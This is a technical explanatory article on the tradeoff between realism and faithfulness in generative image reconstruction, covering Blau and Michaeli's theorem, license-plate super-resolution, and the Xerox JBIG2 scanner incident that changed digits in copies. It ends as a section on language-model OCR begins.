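# Realistic versus faithful output in generative reconstruction

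## Rebuilding something from incomplete data

Generative reconstruction uses a trained model to estimate an original signal, such as a photograph, a recording or a page of text, from an incomplete version. Data may be missing because a distant car covers too few pixels in a photograph, a compressed file leaves out detail to save space, or a fast medical scan collects fewer measurements than a full image needs. Older software mostly smoothed and interpolated between the values it had. A model trained on many real images can add the kind of detail such images usually contain where the input has none.

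Phones now routinely rebuild photos from incomplete data. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a 100x zoom that starts from the few shapes and colours in the shot and "fills in the rest of the missing information" with generative AI. Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, tested the next model's zoom for a week and found it surprisingly useful, but with "glaring caveats" about the AI-enhanced pictures.

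### One blurred plate, several possible originals

Super-resolution is the task of making a large, sharp image from a small one. In *Explorable Super Resolution*, Bahat and Michaeli (2019) took a low-resolution picture of a car's number plate on which the central digit was unreadable, and built a tool that pushes the sharpened version towards any digit the user chooses. Shrinking the sharpened image again must reproduce the small picture exactly. They tried all ten digits. With 0, 1 and 8 the plate showed only minor artefacts, so the picture supported all three roughly equally. The real digit was 1, but ESRGAN, a standard sharpening network, produced a plate that most people would read as 0.

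The sharp plate is the *original*, x, and the small picture is the *degraded input*, y. Bahat and Michaeli relate them as y = Hx, where H stands for blurring the image and then discarding most of the pixels. Shrinking an image fourfold in each direction leaves one number for every sixteen, and many different sets of sixteen pixels lead to the same number. Because there are fewer equations than unknowns, no amount of computing power can recover x from y alone, and any further detail has to come from outside the picture.

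The *prior* supplies information from outside the input. It is what a system has already learned about which signals are common. For number plates, this includes the shapes of letters and digits and where they tend to occur. Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition* that a network learns which characters are possible at each position. This helps on plates from the country in the training data but can mislead on plates from elsewhere.

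Combining the prior with the input gives the *posterior*, the range of possible originals with their probabilities once the degraded input is known. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

A candidate plate is more probable if it would have produced this input and if plates like it are common. As an invented example, suppose the posterior for the central digit is 50% for 0, 30% for 1 and 20% for 8.

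Forensic researchers have built systems that output a posterior of roughly this kind. In *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates*, Lorch, Agarwal and Farid (2019) describe a network that gives a probability to each of 37 symbols (26 letters, ten digits and a blank for shorter plates) at each of seven positions. They tested it on 1,000 photographs of real American plates after shrinking them and adding noise. At a width of 25 pixels, with a moderate amount of noise, the most probable character was correct 72.9% of the time, and the correct character was among the top five 93.3% of the time. At 12 pixels, where a character is under two pixels wide, the figures fell to 32.9% and 68.8% even with very little noise. The usual mistakes were between characters that look alike, such as the letter O and 0, B or D. The correct character is therefore often among the top candidates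 but not first, and a single sharpened picture does not show the alternatives.

These probabilities are also estimates. Schirrmacher and colleagues warn that networks are prone to failing silently on images unlike their training data, and that the raw confidence scores can be misleading.

### Averaging the candidates or picking one

Most products show the user only one image, so the designer has to decide how to derive it from the posterior.

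One option is the *posterior mean*, the average of all possible originals weighted by probability. For example, a pixel might be dark if the digit is 0 or 8 and light if it is 1. With the invented figures, it is dark with probability 0.7. If dark is written as 1 and light as 0, painting the pixel fully dark gives an expected squared error of 0.30, and leaving it light gives 0.70. Painting it 0.7 grey gives 0.21, the lowest error of any shade, but no real plate has grey ink at that spot. Across the whole digit, the same calculation produces a smudge in which 0, 1 and 8 faintly overlap.

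Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, filled a grid with 100 small black-and-white images drawn at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. They added noise to the grid and computed the posterior mean, which averages the possible originals weighted by their probability. The digits came back blurred. They also tried outputting the single most probable original at each position, which avoids averaging, but the grid filled up with blanks as the noise increased. This happened because the collection held 5,400 copies of the same blank image, while each handwritten image appeared only once, so the blank was the most probable original once the noise hid the evidence.

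*Posterior sampling* means outputting one possible original, drawn at random according to its probability. The result is always crisp. On the plate, the system would print a clean 0 50% of the time, a clean 1 30% of the time and a clean 8 20% of the time. If the example's probabilities are accurate, the printed digit matches the real one with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so it is wrong 62% of the time. Always printing 0 would look just as clean and be wrong only 50% of the time.

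Modern image sharpeners lean towards sampling. *Hallucination Score*, a 2025 paper, draws the same contrast between older models, which average over the possible solutions and return blur wherever they are uncertain, and generative ones, which produce one particular solution that can be sharp, detailed and completely wrong. This only loosely matches sampling in the strict sense. Bahat and Michaeli note that typical sharpeners of their time received no random input, so the same blurred plate gave the same clean digit every time, and running the software twice would not have revealed any uncertainty.

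### Closeness to the original, and looking genuine

*Distortion* is the average difference between the reconstruction and the original, by a stated measure. The commonest measure is mean squared error. For an image with N pixels, original values xᵢ and reconstructed values x̂ᵢ,

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

and researchers then average this over many images. Papers often report it as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. Computing it requires the original. Researchers have one because they usually start from a sharp image and degrade it themselves; someone with only a blurred plate has nothing to compare against.

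*Realism* is how hard it is to tell a system's outputs, taken together, from genuine data. Papers also call it perceptual quality, perception or naturalness. Blau and Michaeli define it through a guessing game. A judge sees an image which is equally likely to be genuine or the output of the system, and has to say which. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

p = ½ + ½ · d(genuine, output)

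where d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of images. If the two sources match exactly, d is zero, the judge can do no better than toss a coin, and realism is perfect.

That formula doesn't include the original, so a system could ignore the blurred picture, return a sharp photograph of some other car's plate picked at random, and score perfectly. Blau and Michaeli likewise observe that, for natural images in general, random genuine pictures have perfect realism but very large distortion.

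Realism must also be judged across the outputs taken together. If a sharpener turned every doubtful digit into a 0, each plate would pass as real on its own, but a judge who knew how often each digit occurs would notice too many zeros. Realism depends, too, on the source used for comparison. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) treats an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given source, so a scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a member of a digit collection but not as a natural photograph.

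The *tradeoff curve* plots the lowest distortion attainable at each level of realism. Blau and Michaeli's theorem describes its shape.

### Why a low average error does not certify the content

*Faithfulness* means that the output contains nothing the original contradicts or does not support. Distortion does not measure it. In a plate image of 400 by 200 pixels, erasing the middle bar of an 8 turns it into a 0 and changes perhaps 400 of the 80,000 pixels from dark to light, for a mean squared error of 0.005. Fading the whole plate instead, so that every pixel is off by a tenth of the range, gives an error of 0.01, though everyone can still read the plate correctly. Mean squared error therefore ranks the plate with the wrong number as the better reconstruction.

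Real tests show a milder version of the same effect. *CharDiff-LP* (Na, Park and Kim, 2025) compared systems for restoring degraded licence plates by running a fixed character recogniser on their output. A plain diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, reached a PSNR of 23.98 decibels with a character error rate of 21.2%. A rival that also used a recogniser's guesses about the text had a slightly worse PSNR, 23.75, but an error rate of 15.7%. Choosing between these two systems by PSNR would therefore mean choosing the one with more wrong characters. This is only one pair, however, and the gap is small. Across the whole comparison, PSNR and legibility mostly improved together and the best system led on both, so distortion does carry some information about content.

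*Hallucination Score* studies *hallucination*, plausible content in the output that has no basis in the original, across photographs in general. The paper uses GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to grade hallucination in sharpened pictures from 1 to 5. Eleven people also rated 276 pictures, and the model's grades differed from the average human grade by about as much as individual raters' grades did. Across 3,000 test images and four sharpening models, the model's grades had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with mean squared error (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.17 with a popular learned measure of visual similarity. The paper singles out text as a case where a small change in pixels can greatly change the meaning.

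Its grading scheme relies heavily on whether the invented detail looks out of place to a person, which works for a mangled face. It is less useful for a *substitution error*, where a clean, plausible element replaces a different one in the original. A well-formed 0 on a number plate looks ordinary even when the original character was something else. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, propose a test that suits this case better. Someone describes the relevant part of each image in words, and the descriptions are compared. For a number plate, that means reading out the number. They acknowledge that the result depends on the observer and the language.

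Checking the output against the degraded input does not show that the output is correct either. Bahat and Michaeli showed that forcing a sharpened image to match its input can never increase the squared error, and the constraint improved one network's results by 0.07 decibels at fourfold enlargement. The constraint is sensible, but the plates with 0, 1 and 8 all satisfied it exactly, and at least two of them were wrong.

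### Blur that a reader can see, and errors that nobody can

*Visible degradation* is blur, blockiness, noise or a gap that shows the reader that information is missing. Hofer and Böhme compare it with substitution, using a detail from a compressed photograph that contains a row of printed numbers. The *rate* of a compressed file is the number of bits it uses, usually given in bits per pixel for images. They compressed the original from 11.90 bits per pixel to 0.46 in two ways. Ordinary JPEG left the digits blocky and hard to read. HiFiC, a learned compressor, produced crisp, legible digits but changed 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. Google's text recognition software also read the wrong number. A reader can see that the JPEG is unreliable but has no reason to hesitate before copying the number from the HiFiC version.

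Phone zoom can also change the characters on a license plate. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) show a plate on which enhancement turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. They consider most invented detail in camera images harmless, mainly sharper edges and texture, but expect more invented detail at higher zoom. They also argue that people give such pictures little scrutiny because they regard photographs straight from the camera as authentic.

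Schirrmacher and colleagues observe that a police investigator can read a moderately poor image of a license plate without help, so reconstruction software matters most when the plate is illegible and the investigator cannot check the software's answer.

Blur is only as reliable a warning as the probabilities behind it. If a system has wrongly put 95% of the probability on the digit 0, its posterior mean is a nearly crisp 0, with a trace of the true digit too faint to notice. Still, some designers now bring blur back deliberately. *TGSR* (2026) describes a sharpener that detects regions where it is likely to invent text and steers them towards a plain enlargement of the input, while fully sharpening the rest of the scene.

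If the photograph of the plate were clear enough that only one digit fitted it, the average and the random draw would be the same crisp, correct image. The difficulty starts when missing information leaves several originals possible, whether the system is enlarging a photograph, copying a page of figures on an office scanner or transcribing speech. When does making the output look realistic make it less faithful, and what can anyone guarantee about the parts the system filled in?

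## The proof that realism costs accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved that every restoration task limits how realistic any system's outputs can be at a given average error. The proof is a few lines long and assumes almost nothing about images, so it applies to any signal that has a probability distribution.

The proof treats the original X as a random draw from the genuine distribution, which makes the degraded input Y and the reconstruction X̂ random too. The system receives only Y and may use randomness, so p(x̂ | y), the probability of each output for each input, describes it completely. A sharpener that always produces the same output for a given input is the special case in which that output has probability 1.

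Write Δ(x, x̂) for the distortion measure, which is zero when the reconstruction equals the original. Write d for a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two distributions match and positive when they differ. Blau and Michaeli then define

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) over all p(x̂ | y) with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

P(D) is the smallest possible gap between the distribution of a system's outputs and that of real data, among all systems whose average distortion is at most D. A lower value means better realism. Because the minimum covers every possible system, including those nobody has built yet, more training data or a larger network cannot get below the curve.

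### What the best judge can detect

Total variation distance is a natural choice for d because it fixes the best judge's success rate in the guessing game, ½ + ½ d. That formula follows from the judge's best strategy, which is to name whichever source gives the image x the higher probability. The chance of being right is then

Σ ½ · max(p_X(x), p_X̂(x))

The larger of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|. Each distribution sums to 1, so the expression becomes ½ + ¼ Σ |p_X(x) − p_X̂(x)|. Total variation distance is half the sum of those absolute differences, which gives the formula. At a distance of 0.3, for example, the best judge is right 65% of the time. Human judges may do worse than the best strategy, so they may fail to spot the fakes even when d is not small.

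### Why the curve falls and bends

P(D) never increases as D increases. If someone raises the limit on average distortion from 0.2 to 0.3, every system that met the old limit also meets the new one, so the minimum over all the systems now allowed cannot be higher than before.

The curve is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Blau and Michaeli prove this by mixing system A, the most realistic at distortion limit D₁, with system B, the most realistic at D₂. For each input, the mixed system runs A with probability λ and B otherwise.

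1. The average distortion of the mixture is the weighted average of A's and B's, so it is at most λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂.
2. The outputs of the mixture follow the distribution λp_A + (1 − λ)p_B.
3. If d is convex in its second argument, the divergence of this blended distribution from the genuine one is at most λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂).
4. The mixture is only one candidate at its distortion limit. The best candidate does at least as well, so P(λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂) ≤ λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂).

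Total variation and most other common divergences meet the condition in step 3. Without this condition, the curve could have a different shape, but it would still never rise.

The proof holds for any measure Δ of the difference between two images, because Step 1 requires only that the average of Δ over a mixture equal the weighted average of its values for the components. Researchers had often blamed the conflict on the crudeness of mean squared error and looked for a measure that agreed better with human taste. A better measure changes the curve, and Blau and Michaeli found the conflict milder for measures that capture similarity of content, but the theorem still applies.

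The theorem does not show that realism always reduces accuracy, because a curve that never rises could still be flat. For example, a signal might be −1 or 1 with equal probability, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the sign of the noisy value gives the lowest possible error rate, about 16%. The guesses are also −1 half the time and 1 half the time, like the original signal, so they are perfectly realistic with no loss of accuracy.

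Now suppose the signal can also be 0, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for −1, 0 and 1. The most probable original is never 0, whatever the noisy value. A system that minimises wrong answers therefore never outputs 0, although 20% of the originals are 0, and counting its outputs would reveal the difference.

Blau and Michaeli show that the coincidence in the two-valued case is fragile. The output with the lowest expected error depends only on the posterior for that input, not on how often the input occurs. If some inputs become more common, the system still gives the same answers to each of them, while the genuine distribution shifts. The output distribution matches the genuine one under every such change only if the system samples from the posterior. But a system that minimises error can randomise only between outputs that tie for the lowest error. So if the degradation loses information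 and the error measure has a single best system, some small change in the statistics will make that system unrealistic. If several systems tie for best, at least one of them is unrealistic even without such a change.

Improving accuracy worsens realism, and vice versa, only when a system is close to the curve. A system well above the curve can improve both together, and a better network often does. Because the curve is convex, the tradeoff is harshest at its two ends, where a very accurate system gives up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy and a very realistic one takes on a lot of error for a little more realism.

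### Perfect realism costs at most 3 decibels

Blau and Michaeli also give an upper bound on how much realism must increase squared error. For a given degraded input y, let m be the posterior mean and v the average squared distance between m and the possible originals. The output m has expected squared error v, and any other output c has expected squared error v + |c − m|², so m is the most accurate output.

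With posterior sampling, the original and the output are two independent draws from the same posterior. Expanding the squared distance around m gives

E|X − X̂|² = E|X − m|² + E|X̂ − m|² − 2·E[(X − m)·(X̂ − m)] = v + v − 0

The last term is zero because the draws are independent and each averages to m. Averaged over all inputs, the mean squared error of posterior sampling is exactly twice the minimum. For the number plate pixel that is dark with probability 0.7, the error is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for the grey answer.

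Posterior sampling is also perfectly realistic. Summing p(x | y)·p(y) over all inputs gives p(x), so the outputs together follow the true distribution. Doubling the squared error lowers the PSNR by 10·log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels, so perfect realism never requires giving up more than that if the system knows the true posterior. A sampler with a badly wrong posterior can do much worse.

*Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) offers some practical support for this figure. It describes an image decoder with an adjustable setting that trades accuracy for realism. On pictures of bedrooms, the realism score stopped improving much once PSNR had fallen by about 3 decibels. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) explains that the same factor of two holds when the system also has a limited number of bits.

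### The exact curve for squared error

Perfect realism reduces accuracy by at most three decibels, and usually by less. In *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021) derived the full tradeoff curve for squared error. They measure realism by the *Wasserstein-2 distance*, which is the square root of the mean squared distance between genuine signals and outputs when they are paired to make that mean as small as possible.

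Let D* be the minimum mean squared error, which the posterior mean attains, and let P* be the Wasserstein-2 distance between the posterior mean's outputs and genuine data. Turning the question round to ask for the lowest distortion at each level of realism, they obtain

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)² for P below P*

and D(P) = D* for any larger P. Two numbers therefore fix the whole curve, whatever the signal and the degradation.

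The system's only input is Y, so its output cannot correlate with the part of the original that the posterior mean misses. The total error is therefore D* plus the mean squared distance between the output and the posterior mean. D* is unavoidable, so minimising the error means staying as close as possible to the posterior mean while bringing the outputs within P of genuine data. The posterior mean's outputs are at distance P* from genuine data. By the triangle inequality, they have to move by at least P* − P, which adds at least (P* − P)² to the error. Moving in a straight line towards the genuine distribution achieves this minimum.

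With perfect realism, the lowest achievable mean squared error is D* + P*². One way to pair outputs with genuine signals is to match each original to its own posterior mean, which gives a mean squared distance of D*. The best pairing has a mean squared distance of P*², which therefore can't exceed D*, so the lowest error is again at most 2D*. Freirich and colleagues find that it equals 2D* when the degradation leaves some components of the signal fully recoverable and completely erases the rest. Most real degradations leave partial information about many components, so the researchers conclude that posterior sampling is often needlessly inaccurate.

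The extra error grows with the square of the improvement in realism, so the first improvements add little error. Closing half the gap between the posterior mean and genuine data adds only a quarter of the error that closing all of it would. This is also easy to do, because Freirich and colleagues prove that averaging the outputs of the two extreme systems, pixel by pixel and with suitable weights, gives an optimal system for any point in between.

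These halfway systems might not fool anyone, however, because a good score under one definition of realism can mean little under another. For the plate pixel, an equal blend of the grey answer and a random draw is either 0.85 or 0.35 on the scale from light to dark. Its Wasserstein distance from genuine ink is half that of the grey answer, but no genuine pixel has either shade, so the best judge would identify the blend every time.

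### A noisy number

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with a single number instead of an image. The original X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution. An estimate aY has mean squared error 1 + 2a² − 2a, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at a = ½.

The estimates Y/2 bunch too closely around zero, though. Y has variance 2, so Y/2 has variance ½, while the originals have variance 1. Dividing Y by √2 instead restores the variance to 1 and makes the outputs standard normal. The error is then 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The formula gives the same error, since P* is the difference between the two standard deviations, 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586.

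| Rule | Output when Y = 2 | Mean squared error | Variance of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, Y/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best realistic estimate, Y/√2 | 1.41 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Posterior sampling | random, usually 0.3 to 1.7 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ignore Y and draw a fresh number | random, usually −1 to 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

All the estimates except the posterior mean are perfectly realistic. Posterior sampling has the full 3 decibels more error than the posterior mean, while the best realistic estimate has only 0.7 decibels more here, or 17%. It also uses no randomness, and gets the right spread by scaling up the posterior mean. When Y is 2, for example, the original is 1 on average, but the estimate is 1.41.

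Perfect realism adds more error as the input gets noisier. With a noise variance of 0.25, the same calculation gives a minimum error of 0.2, and perfect realism raises it by less than 6%. With a noise variance of 9, the minimum error is 0.9, and perfect realism raises it by 52%.

### A digit nobody can read

Digits differ from continuous numbers because no sensible value lies halfway between a 6 and an 8. Suppose a smudge looks the same whichever digit lies underneath, and that 70% of such smudges hide a 6 and 30% an 8. Always answering 6 is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest possible error rate, but the output contains no 8s. The total variation distance between the output and the true digits is 0.3, so a judge shown one digit, equally likely to come from either source, can tell which it was 65% of the time.

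Perfect realism requires 30% of the answers to be 8. The smudge contains no information about which ones should be, so the system must choose them at random. Its error rate is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the system answers 8 with some smaller probability q, the error rate D is 0.30 + 0.4q and the distance P is 0.3 − q. The curve is therefore the straight line D(P) = 0.42 − 0.4P, for P between 0 and 0.3. Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024), in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, proved that the curve consists of straight segments whenever the signal and the input can take only finitely many values.

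Their formula for two-valued signals also covers cases where perfect realism does not reduce accuracy. Suppose half the smudges are faintly legible and hide a 6 with probability 0.9, while the other half hide a 6 with probability 0.5. Overall, 70% are still 6s. A system can answer 6 for every faintly legible smudge and 8 for 60% of the others, since either answer is equally likely to be wrong for those. It then prints the right proportion of 8s and has the minimum error rate, 30%. Posterior sampling would err 34% of the time.

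Always answering 6 and matching the genuine proportions both produce a clean, well-formed digit every time. Always answering 6 is wrong 30% of the time because it prints a digit although the input does not determine one. Matching the proportions adds only another 12 percentage points of error. A grey overlap of 6 and 8 would mislead nobody, but a judge would recognise it as artificial every time.

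Perfect realism can be achieved with less than twice the substitution errors made by always choosing the most probable candidate. If that candidate is right with probability 1 − e, always choosing it errs at rate e. Posterior sampling is perfectly realistic, and its output and the true value are two independent draws from the posterior. They agree with probability at least (1 − e)², so sampling errs at a rate of at most 2e − e², which is less than 2e. A system that gets more digits wrong than this has another problem, such as wrong probabilities or a failure to use what the input shows.

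### Early experiments, and systems that came closer to the boundary

Blau and Michaeli tested the idea on the grid of noisy handwritten digits. They used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which trains two networks together: a generator that produces images, and a critic that learns to separate them from genuine ones. They trained the generator to minimise

mean squared error + λ · (the critic's measure of unrealism)

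and repeated the training with different values of λ from 0 to 0.3. At λ = 0 only the squared error matters. As λ rose, the digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate, and the measured points formed a steadily falling curve.

The experiment also shows that a sensible method can be far from the boundary. The rule that outputs the most probable original, which filled the grid with blanks, had the same squared error as one of the GANs, but the GAN's digits were far more realistic. That GAN's output was also almost as realistic as digits drawn at random without using the input, and its error was much lower. The true boundary for this task is unknown, but the GAN trained for accuracy alone came very close to one end of it, the posterior mean.

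They also compared 16 super-resolution algorithms on a standard set of photographs enlarged fourfold. They measured realism with NIQE, which compares a picture's statistics with those of natural photographs and doesn't need the original. They measured distortion in six ways, ranging from root mean squared error to the distance between features inside an image-recognition network. When they plotted realism against each distortion measure, no algorithm was in the corner for low distortion and high realism. Among the algorithms nearest that corner, those with better realism had worse distortion, although further away the two improved together. Until 2016 every algorithm had low distortion and poor realism, and GANs were among the first methods to leave that region.

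This is good evidence that the methods of the time faced a conflict, but weak evidence about where the boundary lies. A corner may be empty only because no method has reached it yet. NIQE is also only a stand-in for realism, since it scores pictures one at a time. Blau and Michaeli noted that the most realistic algorithms had almost √2 times the root mean squared error of the most accurate ones, and √2 is the factor that posterior sampling would give. The best possible realistic system usually does better than posterior sampling, which suggests that these algorithms had room to improve.

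In 2021, Freirich and colleagues estimated a boundary for 12 algorithms. They treated EDSR, the most accurate network in the comparison, as the posterior mean, and compared the statistics of 1.6 million small image patches. No algorithm fell below the estimated boundary. Blending EDSR's output with that of the GAN-based ESRGAN came closer to the boundary than the existing methods did. One blend had nearly the same root mean squared error as an older GAN (18.15 against 18.09) and better realism. However, the estimate depends on EDSR, so a more accurate network would move the boundary.

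Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) later built a system directly on this theory in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*. It first estimates the posterior mean, then uses a second network to move that estimate to the distribution of genuine images by a short path. On 3,000 degraded portraits, it reached a PSNR of 26.37 decibels and an FID of 37.46. FID measures realism by comparing the statistics of outputs and genuine images, and lower is better. The closest rival in realism had an FID of 38.43 and a PSNR of 24.80. The new method could be both more accurate and slightly more realistic only because the rival was not at the boundary.

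Ohayon and colleagues also trained competing methods with the same network design and settings. In most tasks, their own method had clearly lower error than posterior sampling without losing realism. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (*Flow Map Denoisers*, 2026) trained a single model that can move along the curve, but their proof that it is optimal covers only a simple Gaussian signal.

### What the theorem leaves out

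Realism and accuracy conflict only when the input has lost information, so the conflict disappears when a license plate is clear enough to fit only one number. The tradeoff cannot explain why a system changes a digit that is clear in its input.

P(D) also describes averages over a whole distribution. An average error of 0.01 can mean an error of 0.01 on every image, or 99 perfect images and one with an error of 1. In the smudge example, always answering 6 gets every true 6 right and every true 8 wrong. Matching the proportions gets 30% of the 6s and 70% of the 8s wrong. This produces more errors in total but fewer on the rarer digit, and neither P nor D measures how the errors are divided between the digits.

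The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, measure realism separately for each group by comparing genuine images of its members with their reconstructions. If a system is perfectly realistic overall, anything too common in one group's reconstructions must be too rare in the others'. When two groups make up 90% and 10% of the images, the total variation distance must therefore be nine times as large for the smaller group. A perfectly realistic system cannot treat these two groups equally unless both distances are zero. Ohayon and colleagues also prove that the distances cannot both be zero when the degradation makes the groups' images overlap more than the originals did.

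The theorem also does not distinguish an error in the texture of a wall from an error in a digit. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) add a third measure that is closer to meaning, the rate at which a classifier assigns the reconstruction to the wrong category. They show that, for a fixed classifier, the lowest possible error rate never rises, and usually falls, as the limits on distortion and unrealism loosen. A system that keeps both very low may unavoidably produce more misclassified reconstructions than one designed for recognition.

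Liu and colleagues also prove that reconstruction cannot add evidence about the category. The best classifier working on the reconstruction makes at least as many mistakes as the best classifier working on the degraded input. A classifier trained on sharp images may still do better on a sharpened picture than on a blurred one, because it was not trained on blurred pictures. When the degradation process is known, they recommend training the classifier on degraded examples and skipping the reconstruction.

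## Scanners and document readers that change digits

In July 2013, a Xerox WorkCentre scanned a construction plan and printed a copy with the wrong areas for some rooms. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, by the German technology researcher David Kriesel, describes a copy that labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room beside it as 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* gives one of the changes as 21.11 to 14.13. The wrong figures were sharp and neatly laid out, so a reader had to compare them with the drawing to notice anything odd.

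Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so the scanner only had to save a picture of the page. A WorkCentre 7535 made the same mistakes every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs.

A cost table scanned several weeks earlier had the same problem. A 65 had become an 85, which stood out only because the figures in such tables normally rise from line to line. Kriesel then printed a page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it. Many sixes came back as eights, with correct sixes all around them. The false eights had the dent on the left side that a 6 lacks, so the machine had pasted in a complete 8.

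### Xerox's changing account

Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July. The support staff had never heard of it, but they reproduced it. After a week without a solution, he published his findings. On 6 August a reader found a notice about character substitution in the copier's administration panel. It appeared only if someone changed the compression setting. A Xerox vice president, Rick Dastin, told Kriesel the same day that the company knew substitutions could occur in the mode it called "normal", and that the manuals mentioned them.

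Xerox's first press statement recommended the factory default quality level, called "higher". The next day the company announced a patch and assured customers that the factory settings, which it defined as "higher" compression and at least 200 dots per inch, would not cause substitutions. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the errors at "higher" and 300 dots per inch. On 12 August he reported that Xerox had confirmed a roughly eight-year-old software bug that could change numbers in every compression mode.

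So there were two separate faults. Xerox had knowingly accepted substitutions in one mode, with a warning that few users would see, and a bug had spread them to modes it believed were safe. The first patches came out on 22 August and removed the pattern matching altogether. Kriesel put the number of affected machines in the hundreds of thousands. Xerox had no central list of customers, so he could not tell how many machines received the patch.

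### How a 6 becomes an 8

The scanners saved pages in JBIG2, a format for black-and-white images. It suits text because a page contains the same characters many times over. The compression works in four steps:

1. The software cuts the page into small patches, roughly one per character.
2. It compares the patches and groups those that look alike.
3. It stores one representative patch for each group. For every other member it stores only a position and a reference to the representative.
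4. To display the page, a viewer pastes the representative at each of those positions.

A page with 300 copies of the letter e then needs only one picture of an e. This is *pattern matching and substitution*, and it is lossy because the file no longer contains the other 299 patches. JBIG2 defines how a viewer decodes the file, but the scanner's software decides which patches are alike. PDF Tools' *is jbig2 soon banned* (2015) explains that most compressors have a setting for how similar two patches must be to share one picture, and that a carelessly chosen value lets the compressor replace a 6 with a stored 8.

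That threshold is hard to choose for small type. At 200 dots per inch, a 7-point digit is about 14 pixels tall and 10 wide, or 140 pixels in all. Suppose ink and scanning noise make two printed 6s differ in six pixels. Closing the gap at the upper right of a 6, which makes it an 8, might also change only six pixels. A threshold loose enough to group all the 6s would then include an 8, and if that 8 became the representative, every 6 in the group would print as an 8.

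*Soft pattern matching* adds a correction. The file also records which pixels differ between the representative and the actual patch:

difference = original ⊕ representative

Here ⊕ gives 1 where two pixels differ and 0 where they agree. The viewer flips the pixels marked 1 and recovers the original patch exactly. If the software matches a 6 with an 8, the file has to store six more differences, which takes more space, but the page still shows a 6. Kriesel concludes that Xerox's software seems to have left out this correction step.

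### What the German ruling prohibits

*TR RESISCAN* (2017), a guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), applies when an organisation scans paper documents and then destroys them, and it excludes long-term archiving. It prohibits "symbol coding" and refers to the JBIG2 standard for an explanation. The earlier wording, reproduced in Johnson (2015), *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, prohibits pattern matching and substitution, as well as soft pattern matching, without naming JBIG2. Kriesel's timeline, which records that BSI banned JBIG2 for archival purposes in March 2015, does not match the actual rule. Johnson describes the rule as mandatory for federal agencies, but the guideline is, by its own terms, a recommendation unless other law makes it binding.

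The same paragraph of the guideline accepts lossy compression in general but singles out symbol coding because an inaccurate or faulty version can swap characters. It adds that even a correct version cannot provide legal certainty, since nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the page. This argument is strong against lossy symbol coding but weaker against soft pattern matching with complete differences, which restores every pixel. However, a blanket ban is easier to enforce than a requirement that every manufacturer implement the correction properly. Readers disagreed about what the 2015 rule covered. PDF Tools took it to exclude JBIG2 even in lossless form, while Johnson thought it did not affect JBIG2 without pattern matching.

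### The scanner did not have to guess

Blau and Michaeli's theorem does not explain the Xerox errors, because it concerns inputs that have lost information and the scanner had access to the whole page. Kriesel stresses that the software also changed characters that were small but perfectly readable. A stricter threshold for matching characters, or storing the difference between each character and its match, would have kept the right digit in a somewhat larger file.

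Nobody had trained the scanner on genuine documents or designed it to produce realistic ones. Its closest equivalent to a prior was the rule that patches that look alike are the same character. Its output was also not perfectly realistic by the strict definition, because a judge who counted the digits on Kriesel's test page would have found too many eights.

The case does resemble later ones in that the viewer could only paste clean patches taken from real print. When a patch fell between a 6 and an 8, the viewer could not show the doubt with a grey or blocky digit, the way ordinary JPEG would have. Learned image compressors can also turn one crisp digit into another, though by a different mechanism.

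### Document readers with a language model inside

*Optical character recognition* (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Traditional OCR programs recognise characters from their shapes, with little or no information about which words are likely. Many organisations are replacing them with *vision-language models*, which encode the image as numbers and then write the text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the image and the text so far. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as faithful transcription, meaning that the output must be complete and the image must contain visible evidence for every element of it.

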